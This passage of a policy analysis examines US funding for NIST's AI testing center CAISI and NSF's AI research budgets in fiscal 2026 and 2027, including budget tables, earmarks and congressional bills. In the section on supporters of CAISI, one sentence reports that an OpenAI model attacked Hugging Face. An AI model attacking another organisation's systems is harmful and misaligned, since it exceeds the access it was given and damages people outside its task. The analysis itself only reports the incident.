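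Neither the floor nor the ceiling guarantees CAISI any money. In an April 2026 letter on the website of Americans for Responsible Innovation, House members described the outcome as $55 million for AI research, "with $10 million allocated" to the center, which suggests they understood the smaller sum as part of the larger one. Whether or not it is, NIST could spend the full $55 million on AI work elsewhere in its laboratories, give the center nothing, and still follow both instructions. The letter treated the ceiling as an allocation, repeating the error in public accounts of the institute's first $10 million in 2024.

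Section 4 of the act, as printed in the Congressional Record (2026), gives the explanatory statement the same effect as one from a formal House-Senate conference committee. That does not make the $55 million legally binding, but Federal Budget IQ reports that, under other rules set by Congress, agencies need the committees' approval before cutting or redirecting money from any program listed in the report.

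Outside support for the money came mainly from technology advocacy groups. Public Knowledge and its allies had complained about NIST's losses in their May 2025 letter, before either committee wrote its bill. When the House passed the final text, MacKenzie, writing for Americans for Responsible Innovation in *Minibus Boosts Funding for Key Tech Agencies, Programs*, welcomed what he called a "major increase" for NIST. It is hard to tell how much influence these groups had. The House committee asked a long list of questions about Chinese models and wanted the answers sent to the China select committee, which suggests that rivalry with China mattered at least as much as advocacy in securing the CAISI money.

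### Why "Congress restored NIST" is only partly true

Szakal and NIST's budget director, Thomas Gates, presented the clearest account of the outcome in a table in March 2026. The amounts below are in millions of dollars.

| | Fiscal 2024 | Fiscal 2025 | Fiscal 2026 request | Fiscal 2026 enacted | Change from fiscal 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory programs (STRS) | 857.2 | 857.2 | 707.2 | 843.9 | −13.3 |
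| Earmarks in STRS | 222.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 405.3 | +405.3 |
| MEP and Manufacturing USA | 212.0 | 212.0 | 37.0 | 212.0 | 0.0 |
| Facilities maintenance and repair | 87.8 | 87.8 | 87.8 | 128.0 | +40.2 |
| Earmarked construction | 80.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 257.9 | +257.9 |
| Total | 1,460.0 | 1,156.9 | 831.9 | 1,847.1 | +690.2 |

NIST's total budget rose by $690.2 million, or 60 percent. Earmarks made up $663.2 million of the increase, about 96 percent. Without them, the budget would have grown by roughly $27 million, because Congress added $40.2 million to maintain and repair NIST's own buildings and cut $13.3 million from its laboratory programs.

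Congress reversed most of the cut the President requested. It kept MEP's funding intact and gave laboratory programs $843.9 million instead of the requested $707.2 million, restoring about 91 percent of the $150.0 million the administration wanted to cut from them. The $136.7 million restored is a large sum for an agency that expected to lose a fifth of the positions in its research account. In September 2025, the House committee's bill had given good reason to expect a much worse result for the laboratories.

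The new level was 1.5 percent below the $857.2 million the laboratories had received in each of the previous two years, and about 5 percent below the $890.5 million of fiscal 2023, before allowing for inflation. Szakal and Gates said NIST would protect its priorities, including critical and emerging technologies, and spread the reduction over the rest of its work.

Supporters' summaries of the bill obscured this. Senate Democrats wrote that Congress was investing $1.25 billion in research advances in fields such as AI, quantum science and carbon dioxide removal. That is the STRS total, and almost a third of it was earmarks. Some earmarked projects may well support useful research, but the earmarked money cannot pay for NIST's evaluators. Both committees also told NIST to oversee these projects as carefully as its other outside partnerships, which takes some staff time at an agency that had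 been losing staff.

Earmarks also help explain why the bill passed so easily. The CJS bill contained more than $1.7 billion of them across all its agencies, after a year with none, and nearly two fifths of that money was in NIST's accounts. Members of both parties could vote for projects at home along with the science budget. According to Federal Budget IQ, the compromise gave legislators these projects, new investment in the science agencies, and a way to avoid another full-year continuing resolution. The laboratories may have benefited from that coalition, since a continuing resolution would have left NIST without the directions on AI. However, a resolution that simply continued the fiscal 2025 level would have given the laboratories $13.3 million more.

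### Whether there was a cut to CAISI to reject

Congress reversed most of the proposed NIST cut and funded CAISI in the same bill. The administration's request did not specify an amount for CAISI, so Congress was not reversing a proposed cut to the center.

The $150.0 million STRS cut could still have affected CAISI indirectly, because NIST might have filled fewer posts at the center or bought less computing time for it. The department's promise to favor AI makes that less likely, but the promise was weak protection because it included no amount and the account was due to shrink by more than a sixth. It is unknown how NIST would have divided the smaller sum.

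The House committee's bill accepted the laboratory cut, with a laboratory budget within $1.3 million of the President's. It still included up to $10 million for CAISI, the level that later became law, so the center's funding did not depend on Congress restoring the rest of the laboratory budget.

The Senate committee proposed the lowest figure for the center, $6 million, which was below the ceiling Congress had set for the AI Safety Institute in fiscal 2024. The committee may not have intended a reduction, since it described the sum as a way to "further expand" NIST's work and funded the agency's basic AI research separately. The negotiators settled on the House figure, which set the same ceiling as in 2024.

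That ceiling was about 1.2 percent of NIST's laboratory budget, and earmarks in the agency's accounts totaled 66 times the ceiling. Since Congress first set the ceiling, the AI Action Plan had given CAISI more work, and appropriators had added their own instructions on catastrophic risks, testing before release and Chinese models.

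## Fiscal 2027: more for CAISI, less for NIST

On 3 April 2026 President Trump asked Congress to raise CAISI's budget from $11.0 million to $28.0 million for fiscal 2027 and to cut NIST's laboratory programs, which include CAISI, from $843.9 million to $729.2 million. The Commerce Department had given no figure for the center a year earlier, so this was the first Trump request to include one. By late November Congress had not settled either amount, and a stopgap law was holding NIST at its fiscal 2026 level.

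### What the extra money would buy

The expansion of CAISI was the only program increase in NIST's proposed budget. The agency wanted the center to test commercial AI systems for threats including cybersecurity, chemical and biological ones. CAISI would also analyze the most capable Chinese models and their vulnerabilities, and assess AI progress in the United States and abroad. NIST split the money into $11 million for rapid testing of new American and foreign systems and $5 million for research on frontier models and published evaluations of them. It wrote that the $5 million would promote frontier AI that "protects free speech and American values", wording that follows a heading in the AI Action Plan.

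NIST's description of the increase omits the radiological, nuclear and explosives risks of frontier models, which the Action Plan had also assigned to CAISI. It doesn't mention deception or loss of control either. NIST presented the threats it listed as examples, so the center could still spend some of the money on others.

NIST planned to add 34 positions to the 93 it already had for all of its AI work, inside and outside CAISI. The new positions include five AI research scientists, five AI evaluations scientists, four research engineers or scientists, and two senior specialists in offensive cyber operations. Most of the others are computing, data and technical posts, and a few are in management and administration.

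Only one of the 34 listed posts is for an AI standards architect, although Kratsios had told a House hearing in January that CAISI should concentrate on standards. None of the posts has a title in biology or chemistry. The two physical scientists could cover some of the chemical work, but the center would probably have to rely on contractors, other agencies or NIST's own biologists for the biological work.

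NIST budgeted salaries of about $144,000 or $169,000 for every post except the three administrative ones. Those are good government salaries, but Kratsios conceded at a House Science Committee hearing in July that testing and evaluation experts could easily earn more in the private sector. According to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*, he wanted an organization that could bring in talented people for "tours of duty".

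Staff would take up less than a third of the new money in the first year. Salaries and benefits come to $5.1 million because NIST assumed a quarter of the salary money would go unspent while it filled the posts. Research contracts and other outside services come to another $5.1 million, and equipment, communications and utilities to $3.8 million. NIST gave no separate figure for computing power, which will probably be one of the center's larger costs if it tests the biggest models itself.

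NIST projected that CAISI would publish eight reports on frontier models in 2027 with the increase and four without it. By 2029 the numbers would be twelve and five, and over five years the increase would produce 31 more reports. The increase comes to about $4 million for each extra report in 2027. The report count is a crude measure, since much of the center's testing of American models is voluntary and may never be published, and a new team costs money before it produces anything. But it gives Congress something to check, which the $10 million ceiling did not.

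The increase is about a third of the $47.7 million the Biden administration requested for fiscal 2025, though that request covered all of NIST's AI work.

### Why CAISI's base is $10 million in some accounts and $11 million in others

The $10 million figure is the ceiling Congress set for fiscal 2026, and in July FedScoop reported it as the amount the center had received.

NIST doesn't explain why its $11 million figure for CAISI is $1 million higher than Congress's. Its $56 million figure for all AI work in fiscal 2026 is also $1 million above the floor Congress set. The simplest explanation is that NIST chose to add $1 million to its AI work and counted it toward CAISI. That would put the center slightly above Congress's ceiling, unless NIST reads the ceiling as a limit on the center's expansion and not on its whole budget.

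NIST has also given two figures for the requested total. In its submission, it added $16 million to the $11 million base and got $27 million. In June, Gates and Szakal told an audience that CAISI would grow by $17.0 million, to $28.0 million. The difference is an inflation adjustment. NIST started from $56.0 million for all its AI work, added $0.9 million for rising pay and prices, and then added the $16.1 million program increase to reach $73.0 million. Gates and Szakal treated the whole $17.0 million rise as CAISI's, but the center accounts for only about a fifth of the AI work that the inflation money is meant to cover. The lower total is probably closer to what CAISI would have. The calculations below use $28.0 million because it is NIST's most recent figure.

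### What the other laboratories would lose

The laboratory budget would fall by $114.7 million, or 14 percent. Because CAISI is part of that budget and would grow, combined funding for the other programs would fall by more, from $832.9 million to $701.2 million, a loss of $131.7 million, or 16 percent. The table gives the change for each program in millions of dollars, calculated from NIST's submission.

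| Program | Fiscal 2026 enacted | Fiscal 2027 request | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial intelligence, including CAISI | 56.0 | 73.0 | +17.0 (+30%) |
| Quantum science | 90.0 | 62.0 | −28.0 (−31%) |
| Biotechnology and biomanufacturing | 57.4 | 38.0 | −19.4 (−34%) |
| Next-generation communications | 47.2 | 43.1 | −4.1 (−9%) |
| Cybersecurity and privacy | 88.0 | 85.0 | −3.0 (−3%) |
| Fundamental and applied metrology | 253.1 | 204.5 | −48.6 (−19%) |
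| Measurement services | 78.9 | 80.2 | +1.3 (+2%) |
| Exploratory measurement research | 25.4 | 20.0 | −5.4 (−21%) |
| Advanced manufacturing research | 43.4 | 35.9 | −7.5 (−17%) |
| Resilience and fire research | 51.2 | 42.2 | −9.0 (−18%) |
| Center for Neutron Research | 53.3 | 45.3 | −8.1 (−15%) |
| All laboratory programs | 843.9 | 729.2 | −114.7 (−14%) |

In June, Gates and Szakal listed six fields whose funding NIST would "protect" under the request. Two of them, quantum science and biotechnology, would each lose about a third of their funding. "Protect" makes some sense for quantum science, where the administration wanted to undo the increase Congress had just made and return to the fiscal 2025 level of $62.0 million. It makes less sense for biotechnology, which would fall below its fiscal 2025 level of $41.1 million.

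The biotechnology cut could also affect CAISI. The center would have more money to test whether AI models help people make biological weapons, while the part of NIST with the most biologists would have a third less. The request does not require the two groups to work together, but none of CAISI's new posts are for biologists, so it has an obvious reason to ask the other group for help.

In its fiscal 2027 request, NIST kept every existing laboratory position and planned to cut contracts, grants, supplies and equipment instead. In quantum science, for example, grants would absorb $12.3 million of the reduction. In the fiscal 2026 request, the Commerce Department had expected the account to lose 579 positions. One reason for the change is that much of the staff reduction had already happened, with the account falling from 2,675 positions in fiscal 2025 to 2,450 a year later.

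CAISI's increase equals only about 13 percent of what the other programs would lose, and the rest of the money would leave NIST altogether. Congress could pay for the whole increase without adding to the laboratory budget by cutting everything else in that budget by about 2 percent. The administration's choices to strengthen AI testing and to shrink NIST are therefore separate, and Congress could accept one and reject the other.

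The request also resembled the one Congress had rejected three months earlier. The administration again proposed ending federal support for the Manufacturing Extension Partnership (MEP) and requested the same amounts as the year before for Manufacturing USA and for facilities. The total was $22.0 million higher than in the fiscal 2026 request. The whole increase was in the laboratory account, and most of it was the $17.0 million for AI.

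### A cut of 54 percent or 28 percent

NIST requested $853.9 million in total, $993.2 million (54 percent) less than its fiscal 2026 level of $1.847 billion. But $663.2 million of the difference was earmarks, which the administration did not propose to repeat.

Excluding the earmarks, NIST's budget would fall 28 percent, from $1,183.9 million to $854.0 million. The $175 million cut to MEP accounts for more than half of that reduction, cuts to the laboratories for about a third, and a smaller cut to building maintenance for the rest.

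The 28 percent figure better reflects what the administration wanted to do to NIST's own programs, and it happens to match the cut proposed for fiscal 2026. It is still severe compared with the rest of the bill. Congressional Research Service's *Overview of FY2027 Appropriations for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies (CJS)* puts the requested reduction for all agencies in the bill at 9.0 percent, earmarks included. The 16 percent cut to the other laboratory programs is more useful than either total for understanding the programs around CAISI.

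### Who supported a larger CAISI

Support for giving CAISI more money was broad, but few supporters endorsed the administration's figure. The letter of 21 April 2026 that described the center's fiscal 2026 money as an allocation went to the four leaders of the House Appropriations Committee and its CJS subcommittee. Its 26 signatories were advocacy groups, companies, universities and trade bodies. Americans for Responsible Innovation heads the list, which also includes AI safety organizations such as the Center for AI Safety Action Fund and FAR.AI, the software company Workday, the Software & Information Industry Association, Carnegie Mellon University and UC Berkeley.

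The signatories asked Congress to fund both NIST and CAISI above fiscal 2026 levels. They tied the request to the AI Action Plan and American competitiveness, and argued that federal AI governance requires technical standards and objective evaluation. They also asked for money for interpretability, a topic NIST did not mention when it described CAISI's increase.

They did not cite the $28 million for CAISI that the President had proposed less than three weeks earlier. They wanted both CAISI and NIST to grow, and may have preferred not to tie themselves to a request that would expand CAISI but sharply cut the rest of NIST.

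In July, Kratsios told Representative Jay Obernolte that CAISI "can certainly benefit from more resources", a day after OpenAI disclosed that one of its models had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Obernolte cited the attack as evidence that the center's work was urgent. The administration's $28 million request predates the incident. Obernolte thought the center would eventually need about $100 million a year, but his own bill to make it permanent, H.R. 9363, provided $20 million, less than the administration had requested.

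### The House bill

The House Appropriations Committee approved its CJS bill 32–28 on 13 May, according to fedbudgetguy. Representative Hal Rogers of Kentucky, the subcommittee chair and one of the letter's four recipients, reported it to the House two days later as H.R. 8845, *Making appropriations for the Departments of Commerce and Justice* (2026).

The committee treated NIST much as it had the year before. It kept MEP at $175 million and added $274.6 million of earmarks, but accepted the laboratory cut. The laboratories would get $725.4 million, $3.8 million less than the President requested. COSSA's *FY 2027 House CJS Appropriations Analysis* (2026) records that the committee gave the National Science Foundation far more than the President requested, though still 20 percent less than in fiscal 2026.

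Earmarks probably made the laboratories' position worse. The committee set the STRS account at $1,000.0 million, including earmarks. If it chose that round total before adding the earmarks, each earmark reduced the money left for NIST's own scientists.

It is unclear how much of the $725.4 million the committee meant for CAISI. Gates and Szakal compared the House bill with the request account by account but gave no House figure for the center. Any instruction would normally be in the committee's report on the bill, No. 119-652, as the $10 million ceiling was the year before. If the committee agreed to $28.0 million, the other laboratory programs would lose about $135.5 million, slightly more than under the President's request. If it held CAISI at $11.0 million, they would lose $118.5 million. Either way, their funding would fall by between 14 and 16 percent under the House bill.

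Republicans wrote in the House Appropriations Committee's *Fiscal Year 2027 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill* that the bill "appropriately right-sizes federal agencies", a phrase they had used a year earlier, and invests in efforts to counter Communist China. House Appropriations Committee Democrats accused Republicans of attacking American scientific and economic competitiveness by cutting billions from NSF, NASA and NIST.

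This bill would cut NIST's total funding by 30 percent, or 13 percent excluding earmarks. Mondaq's *A Bipartisan Bright Spot* (2026) gave a similar figure, 31 percent, for the bill's science agencies as a group. The article predicted that final negotiations would narrow the differences between agencies whichever party held power. The fiscal 2026 negotiations had restored most of the laboratory money that the House committee's bill would have cut.

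### The Senate draft

The Senate committee never voted on a CJS bill. *The Topline* (2026), a newsletter from the law firm Steptoe, explained that by early September the committee could not hold votes on its bills because of Senator Mitch McConnell's long absence. The two parties also still disagreed about total spending. Steptoe reported growing speculation that the chair, Susan Collins, could post some or all of the bills without a vote, as Patrick Leahy had done for fiscal 2022 and 2023.

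On 12 November the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) posted drafts of five bills, including CJS. The CJS text, *Making appropriations for the Departments of Commerce and Justice* (2026), names Senator Jerry Moran as its sponsor. It is labeled a draft "in preparation for markup" and its June date has no day filled in, which suggests that staff wrote much of it for a vote that never took place. A posted draft carries less weight than a bill the committee has approved, because no senator has had to vote for its figures.

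The draft includes $1.1 billion for NIST, according to Senate Appropriations Committee Republicans' *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*. This is well above the President's $854.0 million but almost a third below the $1,604.5 million the Senate committee recommended a year earlier. It is unclear from the summary whether the $1.1 billion includes earmarks. If it excludes them, funding for NIST's own programs would fall by 3 to 11 percent, depending on how the total was rounded. If it includes them, the cut would be larger, and the Senate's figure for the laboratories might be close to the House's.

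No Senate figure for CAISI has emerged. The Republican summary doesn't mention the center. In the overview of its *Explanatory Statement for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2027*, the committee expresses general support for AI research at NIST, NSF and the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration but gives no amount. The table shows what is known about each version, in millions of dollars.

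| | Fiscal 2026 enacted | President's request | House committee bill | Senate draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST total | 1,847.1 | 854.0 | 1,299.8 | About 1,100 |
| Earmarks | 663.2 | 0.0 | 274.6 | Unclear |
| NIST total without earmarks | 1,183.9 | 854.0 | 1,025.2 | Unclear |
| Laboratory programs | 843.9 | 729.2 | 725.4 | Unclear |
| CAISI | 11.0 by NIST's count | 28.0 | Unclear | Unclear |

### The stopgap law and the 11 December deadline

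Congress acted unusually early to avoid a shutdown on 1 October. In July the House passed a continuing resolution that ran to 4 December. The Senate replaced it with a bipartisan version that keeps agencies at fiscal 2026 levels through 11 December. The House accepted that version by 370 votes to 48 on 1 September, and President Trump signed it the next day.

CAISI must therefore wait for any increase. Mondaq's *FY2027 Federal Funding* explains that agencies under a CR generally cannot begin new programs or receive increases unless Congress writes in an exception, known as an anomaly. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*, reported that the September law extended a law on sharing cyber threat information, a federal cybersecurity system, and the Technology Modernization Fund, which had awarded the AI Safety Institute $10 million in 2024.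 Neither he nor Steptoe reported an exception for CAISI.

The immediate loss is small, since the $17.0 million increase, spread evenly over the year, would have brought the center about $3.4 million by 11 December. The effect on hiring is more serious. NIST's estimate of first-year staffing assumes, in effect, that the average new employee starts around the beginning of January, which was already optimistic. The fiscal 2026 law took effect in January 2026, and the administration was still reviewing NIST's spending plan in mid-June. If Congress enacted a fiscal 2027 bill on 11 December and the plan took equally long, NIST would not have an approved plan until at least May 2027, with less than five months of the fiscal year left.

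The White House has asked for exceptions in the next stopgap. Alongside *$3.7 Billion Boost for NSSL Largest Recommended Increase for DAF*, Defense Daily highlighted the requests for more munitions, a new battleship and the Golden Dome missile defense program. It is unclear whether the list also includes CAISI. An exception for CAISI would cost very little compared with the defense items and would let NIST start hiring before Congress finishes the full bill, so a request for one would be a good test of how much the administration wants the $28 million.

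By 20 November the negotiations had stalled. Steptoe's *The Topline* (2026) reported that day that Tom Cole, the House committee's Republican chair, wanted to pass as many full-year bills as possible. Rosa DeLauro, its senior Democrat, preferred to pass the uncontroversial ones along with a short CR into early 2027. Patty Murray, the senior Democrat on the Senate committee, wanted a CR for everything until her party took over the Senate majority in January and could bargain from a stronger position. Some Democrats also wanted to use the bill to end the war in Iran. Steptoe thought a December shutdown was increasingly possible.

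These disputes, all unrelated to CAISI, were holding up the center's $17.0 million. Republicans and Democrats were hundreds of billions of dollars apart on total defense and domestic spending.

If Congress extends the CR into 2027, H.R. 8845 and the Senate draft would expire with the old Congress on 3 January, and a Democratic Senate would write its own version. Democrats objected to the House cuts at NIST, so they would probably seek more money for its laboratories. Senator Maria Cantwell, who helped secure the first $10 million for the AI Safety Institute, is due to chair the Senate Commerce Committee. She would not write the spending bill, but she would have more influence over what Congress asks of NIST.

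Under a full-year CR, CAISI would stay near $11 million unless Congress made an exception, but the NIST laboratories as a whole would keep about $843.9 million. That is $114.7 million more than the President requested and $118.5 million more than the House committee approved. NIST scientists working on quantum sensors or fire safety would therefore be better off under a CR than under either bill that might provide CAISI's increase.

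NIST might still be able to shift some money to the center under a full-year CR, since $17.0 million is only 2 percent of the laboratory budget. But the $10 million ceiling would remain as guidance, and the fiscal 2026 law limits agencies' ability to move funds between programs without congressional approval. NIST would probably need the appropriators' agreement to give CAISI anything close to $28 million.

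## The National Science Foundation: a proposed halving and the place of AI safety research

The National Science Foundation (NSF) was the largest federal funder of university computer science in fiscal 2024, according to the House Science Committee. President Trump asked Congress to cut the agency by more than half for fiscal 2026 and again for fiscal 2027, while naming AI as a priority both times. Congress kept NSF's budget almost level for fiscal 2026 and had not settled the fiscal 2027 budget by late November. NSF publishes a total for its AI spending but none for AI safety, so its budget does not show how these proposals would affect safety research.

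### Two requests for about $4 billion

On 2 May 2025 OMB director Russell Vought asked Congress for $3.9 billion for NSF. *Trump proposes smallest National Science Foundation budget in decades* (Hiar, 2025) reported that the agency's budget was last that low in fiscal 2001. It put the cut at nearly 57 percent, while Axios' *Trump budget proposes big cuts to tech and science agencies* put it at 55.8 percent. The difference matches $234.0 million for construction and large equipment, which Congress had provided for fiscal 2025 as emergency money. The Congressional Research Service's *The National Science Foundation (NSF)* records that President Trump canceled that funding after deciding it did not meet an emergency need.

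In July 2025, the Senate committee voted 19 to 10 to approve a bill that would have given NSF $9.0 billion. *Congress Moves Forward on FY 2026 NSF Funding Proposals*, from the education research association AERA, described that amount as roughly flat and the House cut as larger. The final law gave NSF $8.75 billion, $76 million less than it had available in fiscal 2025.

The main research account stayed at $7,176.5 million for the third year in a row, while the education account fell by $233.8 million, or 20 percent. Congress also cut the agency operations account, which pays for NSF's staff and the management of its awards, from $448.0 million to $355.0 million, the amount the administration had requested.

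The fiscal 2027 request, sent on 3 April 2026, was for $3,963.2 million, 55 percent below the amount in the new law. NSF's headline total is $4,863.2 million because it includes $900.0 million for an Antarctic research ship that would be paid for outside the annual spending bills.

The House committee's bill provides $7.0 billion. A table in COSSA's *Analysis of the FY 2027 House CJS Appropriations Bill* (2026) shows the research account falling by 10.3 percent, but this understates the cut because the bill folds education into that account, as the President had proposed. Funding for research and education together would fall by 20.6 percent. How the committee would divide the smaller sum between them is unclear.

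The Senate draft that Republicans posted in November provides $8.8 billion, about the same as the current level. Until Congress settles on a figure, the stopgap law keeps NSF at its fiscal 2026 level. All these amounts are far below the $18.9 billion that the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 authorized for NSF in fiscal 2027.

The table gives the main figures in millions of dollars. Research and education are combined throughout.

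| | Fiscal 2025 | Fiscal 2026 request | Fiscal 2026 enacted | Fiscal 2027 request | House committee bill | Senate draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSF total | 8,826.0 | 3,903.2 | 8,750.0 | 3,963.2 | 7,000.0 | About 8,800 |
| Research and education | 8,348.5 | 3,276.2 | 8,114.8 | 3,409.5 | 6,440.1 | Unclear |
| Agency operations | 448.0 | 355.0 | 355.0 | 359.7 | 359.8 | Unclear |
| AI, all directorates | 965.2 | 655.2 | Not stated | 655.2 | Not stated | Not stated |
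| Computing directorate | 932.7 | 346.3 | Not stated | 346.3 | Not stated | Not stated |

### One AI total, first a rise and then a cut

The White House wrote in May 2025 that its budget "maintains funding for research in artificial intelligence and quantum information science". It could promise this and still propose halving the National Science Foundation (NSF) because the two fields together made up less than a tenth of the agency's budget. NSF's *Summary Tables*, from the fiscal 2026 request, list $635.7 million for AI and $230.2 million for quantum science in fiscal 2024. The request raised AI by 3.1 percent and quantum science by 0.4 percent. Reaching the President's total required cutting everything else by about 63 percent.

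Some fields would have lost much more than that. Spending on clean energy technology would have dropped from $439.2 million to $3.7 million. Advanced manufacturing, which the administration also called a priority, would have fallen by 65 percent and advanced wireless research by 59 percent.

A year later NSF again requested $655.23 million for AI, and its requests for quantum science and biotechnology were also unchanged. This time, though, the AI request was a 32.1 percent cut, because NSF's spending plan for fiscal 2025 had put AI at $965.2 million. Quantum science would fall by 36.8 percent. Kratsios said in January 2026 that the administration had kept its proposed AI funding consistent, which was true at least of the NSF proposals. But the agency's actual AI spending had grown by half since the year on which the first proposal was based.

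NSF doesn't explain that growth. Its total budget shrank slightly between fiscal 2024 and 2025, so the extra $329.5 million for AI came from other fields, from a wider definition of AI, or from both. In April 2026, more than two months after the law was signed, NSF still listed its AI spending for fiscal 2026 as undetermined.

The administration proposed cutting NSF's AI funding by $310.0 million from the fiscal 2025 plan, about 19 times the $16.1 million program increase it requested for CAISI on the same day. CAISI's increase would pay for testing that NSF grants would not, but the administration's requests for civilian AI research and testing at NIST and NSF still add up to a large net reduction.

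### Whether AI research can survive the cut to computer science

Most of NSF's AI research has come from its Directorate for Computer and Information Science and Engineering (CISE). The fiscal 2027 request would cut CISE's budget by 62.9 percent, from $932.7 million to $346.3 million, and its research spending by 68.2 percent, from $744.4 million to $236.8 million. The total NSF says it will spend on AI is therefore almost twice CISE's entire proposed budget.

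The only available breakdown by directorate is a year older, from the National Science Foundation's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, a chapter of the fiscal 2026 request. Total AI spending would have grown under that request, but the computer science directorate's (CISE's) part would have fallen by $57.6 million, or 16.8 percent. AI spending would have risen from $20.0 million to $50.0 million in the biology directorate and from $2.0 million to $24.0 million in geosciences, with a further $17.0 million for mathematics and the physical sciences.

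These directorates mostly want AI as a tool. The biology directorate's fiscal 2027 plans include data for AI systems, using AI to answer biological questions, and checking the results. This is useful science, but moving AI funding from computing to biology will probably mean less research on AI itself, including its safety.

The proposal would also have cut the computing directorate's other work. CISE planned to spend $284.5 million of its $346.3 million fiscal 2026 budget on AI, leaving $61.8 million for all its other research, such as cybersecurity, networks and programming languages. That was about nine tenths less than the roughly $647 million that research received two years before. A cut that large would likely have disrupted AI research in computer science departments too, because the same faculty and students often do both. AI safety research also uses methods from these other fields,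 such as software verification.

Even these figures are imprecise. The amounts CISE listed for AI and five other priority topics total $361.6 million, more than its entire budget, so NSF must have counted some grants under more than one topic. NSF warns that its topics may overlap.

NSF could therefore maintain its AI total on paper after such a cut if other directorates label enough of their work as AI, but its computer science research programs would have to shrink drastically. Under the request, NSF expects to make 2,100 research grants in fiscal 2027, down from 5,800 in fiscal 2025, and to fund 7 percent of proposals, down from 18 percent. Even in 2021, Sethuraman Panchanathan, then the director, told Congress that NSF was funding only half of what deserved support.

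The number of graduate students paid from NSF grants would drop from 40,200 to 13,000. The request would also cut CyberCorps, a scholarship program that trains cybersecurity staff, from $72.1 million to $21.7 million. This cut could leave fewer trained candidates for the cyber posts that CAISI wants to fill.

### The reasons for the cuts and the replies

The administration gave partly ideological reasons. According to Axios, the first request targeted climate research, clean energy and "low priority areas of science" for cuts. Hiar reported that the White House also wanted to end what it called "woke" social, behavioral and economic research. A year later, the National Science Foundation's *FY 2027 Budget Request* page cited a "constrained fiscal environment" and an end to "woke and weaponized grant programs".

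These reasons explain only part of the cut. NSF's spending on climate research and clean energy would have fallen by about $1.18 billion in the fiscal 2026 request, less than a quarter of the total reduction from fiscal 2024. Adding the entire social science directorate ($150.0 million) barely changes the share. Most of the savings would have come from fields the White House had made no accusations about, including computer science, engineering and physics.

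NSF also draws on the administration's argument for leaving much AI research to industry, saying that it will complement private research. But the AI chapter of the same request says fundamental research is important for keeping AI development from being "driven solely by near-term market forces". That is a reason to spend more on public AI research as private spending grows, yet NSF uses it to support a budget that would spend a third less.

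AAU, which represents leading research universities, objected that the fiscal 2027 request would substantially cut even programs in the administration's own priority areas, including AI and quantum science. NSF's figures support this objection, though universities receive much of NSF's money and could be expected to oppose any cut. FABBS, a federation of behavioral and brain science societies, pointed out in *President’s FY27 Budget Request Slashes Funding for Federal Science Agencies, Again* that Congress had largely rejected similar cuts the year before.

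The Coalition for National Science Funding, an alliance of more than 140 scientific societies, universities and businesses, asked appropriators for at least $9.9 billion in fiscal 2027, arguing that basic research produces technologies like AI, often in ways nobody foresaw. In April 2026 the coalition also opposed the plan to close NSF's social science directorate, which it said plays a "central role in developing artificial intelligence". That claim is hard to support from NSF's budget, since the directorate provided $12.4 million, or about 2 percent, of the agency's AI funding in fiscal 2024. A better case for keeping the directorate is that some questions about AI, such as how people respond to persuasive or mistaken systems, belong to psychology and economics. The administration seemed to accept this in 2025, when it proposed raising the directorate's AI budget to $15.0 million, but the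 next year it proposed closing the directorate.

House appropriators took a middle position. COSSA reports that they cut NSF's funding by 20 percent while telling it to prioritize research that serves national security, including AI and quantum computing, and to expand its partnerships with companies. They also encouraged NSF to support research on AI's implications for society, but took no position on closing the directorate where that research would naturally belong. COSSA complained that such language steers NSF away from basic science and toward commercial application. If COSSA is right, interpretability research would be vulnerable, since much of it is basic science with no immediate product.

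The National Science Board, which sets NSF's policy and approves its largest awards, was absent from most of this debate. President Trump dismissed all 22 of its members on 25 April 2026, and the seats were still vacant in early July.

### Where NSF supports safety research

NSF has had one program dedicated to AI safety by name, Safe Learning-Enabled Systems. It opened in 2023 with $20 million, part of it from the philanthropic funders Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures. The program funded research on how to show, by proof or by evidence, that machine-learning systems will behave safely. The full $20 million equals about 3 percent of what NSF spent on AI in fiscal 2024 alone. The AI chapters of the Trump administration's two budget requests do not mention the program.

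Other NSF programs support safety research among many other things. The table lists those named in either budget request that could plausibly fund work on safety, robustness, interpretability or evaluation.

| Program | Link to safety | Amount | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Learning-Enabled Systems | Direct | $20 million at its launch in 2023, with private partners | Missing from the AI chapters of both requests |
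| Foundational AI research | Includes interpretability, control and robustness | No separate amount | Named in the fiscal 2027 request |
| National AI Research Institutes | Depends on the institute | $100 million announced in 2025 for five institutes and their hub | Continuing, with new money meant for other topics |
| National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) | Gives researchers computing power and data | No amount in the AI chapter | Pilot, which NSF wants to make permanent |
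| AI test beds | Includes evaluation of AI systems | $50 million requested for fiscal 2027 | Proposed |
| Programmable Cloud Labs | Tests new AI-based technologies | No amount in the AI chapter | Proposed for further support |

The AI Action Plan had some effect on how NSF describes its research. In its May 2025 budget request, two months before the plan, NSF promised to support the "explainability and robustness" of AI-based decisions. In its April 2026 request, it promised to support their "interpretability, control and robustness", which closely follows a heading in the plan. NSF requested the same total for AI both times. It may have meant to move money toward these subjects within that total, but it did not say so. The AI chapter also doesn't mention the technology program on interpretability and control that DARPA was supposed to develop with CAISI and NSF under the plan.

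The AI institutes are the largest of these programs whose funding NSF has announced. NSF started them in 2019 as national hubs linking universities, companies and agencies, and there are now 29, according to AAU. In a newsletter to computer scientists, NSF presented the $100 million for five new and continuing institutes as support for the Action Plan. It highlighted materials discovery, collaboration between people and AI, and education. NSF wrote that new investments in fiscal 2027 would go to AI for science and to the overlap between AI and quantum research, in support of the Genesis Mission. An existing institute could still do safety research, but the administration isn't asking for a new one devoted to it.

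NAIRR could matter more for safety than its general purpose suggests, because academics who want to examine large models need computing power that few universities can afford, and NAIRR provides some of it free. NSF wants to take it beyond the pilot stage. CISE's infrastructure budget, which would presumably have to support part of this, would fall by 29.3 percent, much less than its research budget. Researchers might then have better access to computing power but fewer grants to pay the people who use it.

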